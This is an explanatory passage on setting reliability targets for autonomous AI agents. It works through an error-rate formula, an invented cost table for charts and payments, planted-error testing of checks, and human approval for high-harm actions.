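Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more autonomous an agent is, the more reliable it should be. A coding assistant that is right 90% of the time can be useful because a programmer reviews its work, but the same rate may be unacceptable when nobody reviews it.

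A simple calculation makes this more precise. Let *s* be the share of runs that deliver a silent error, *d* the chance that a later check or a person catches the error before it does harm, and *C* the cost of an error that nobody catches. The average loss per run is s × (1 − d) × C. If the owner of the pipeline can accept an average loss of *L*, the limit is:

s ≤ L / ((1 − d) × C)

The following invented cases all allow an average loss of €1 per run. The last column gives the number of clean test runs needed to support the limit at 95% confidence.

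| Use | Cost of an uncaught error | Chance of catching it | Highest acceptable rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart that an analyst reviews | €100 | 80% | 5% | 59 |
| Same chart, published automatically | €100 | 0% | 1% | 299 |
| Automatic payment, reconciled later | €10,000 | 50% | 0.02% | About 15,000 |

Few teams can check 15,000 payments by hand. 300 clean runs support an error rate of about 1%, so the payment system would need other protection. The team could cap the loss from each payment at €200, or add checks that catch 99% of errors before the money leaves. Either change would reduce the average loss to about €1.

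A team also needs to measure how likely its checks are to catch an error. It can plant known errors, for example by deleting one year from the exchange-rate file, and count how many the checks find. Even if the checks find all 20 planted errors, they could still miss up to 14% of similar ones at 95% confidence, and they may miss more of the kinds nobody thought to plant.

Failures that stop the pipeline can have a separate, usually looser limit, because a missing chart often does less harm than a wrong one. Average loss is a poor guide when a single error could ruin a company or injure someone. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, since good behaviour in 99% of cases can hide a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. A person should approve each action that could cause such harm, unless the pipeline has some other way to prevent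 it.
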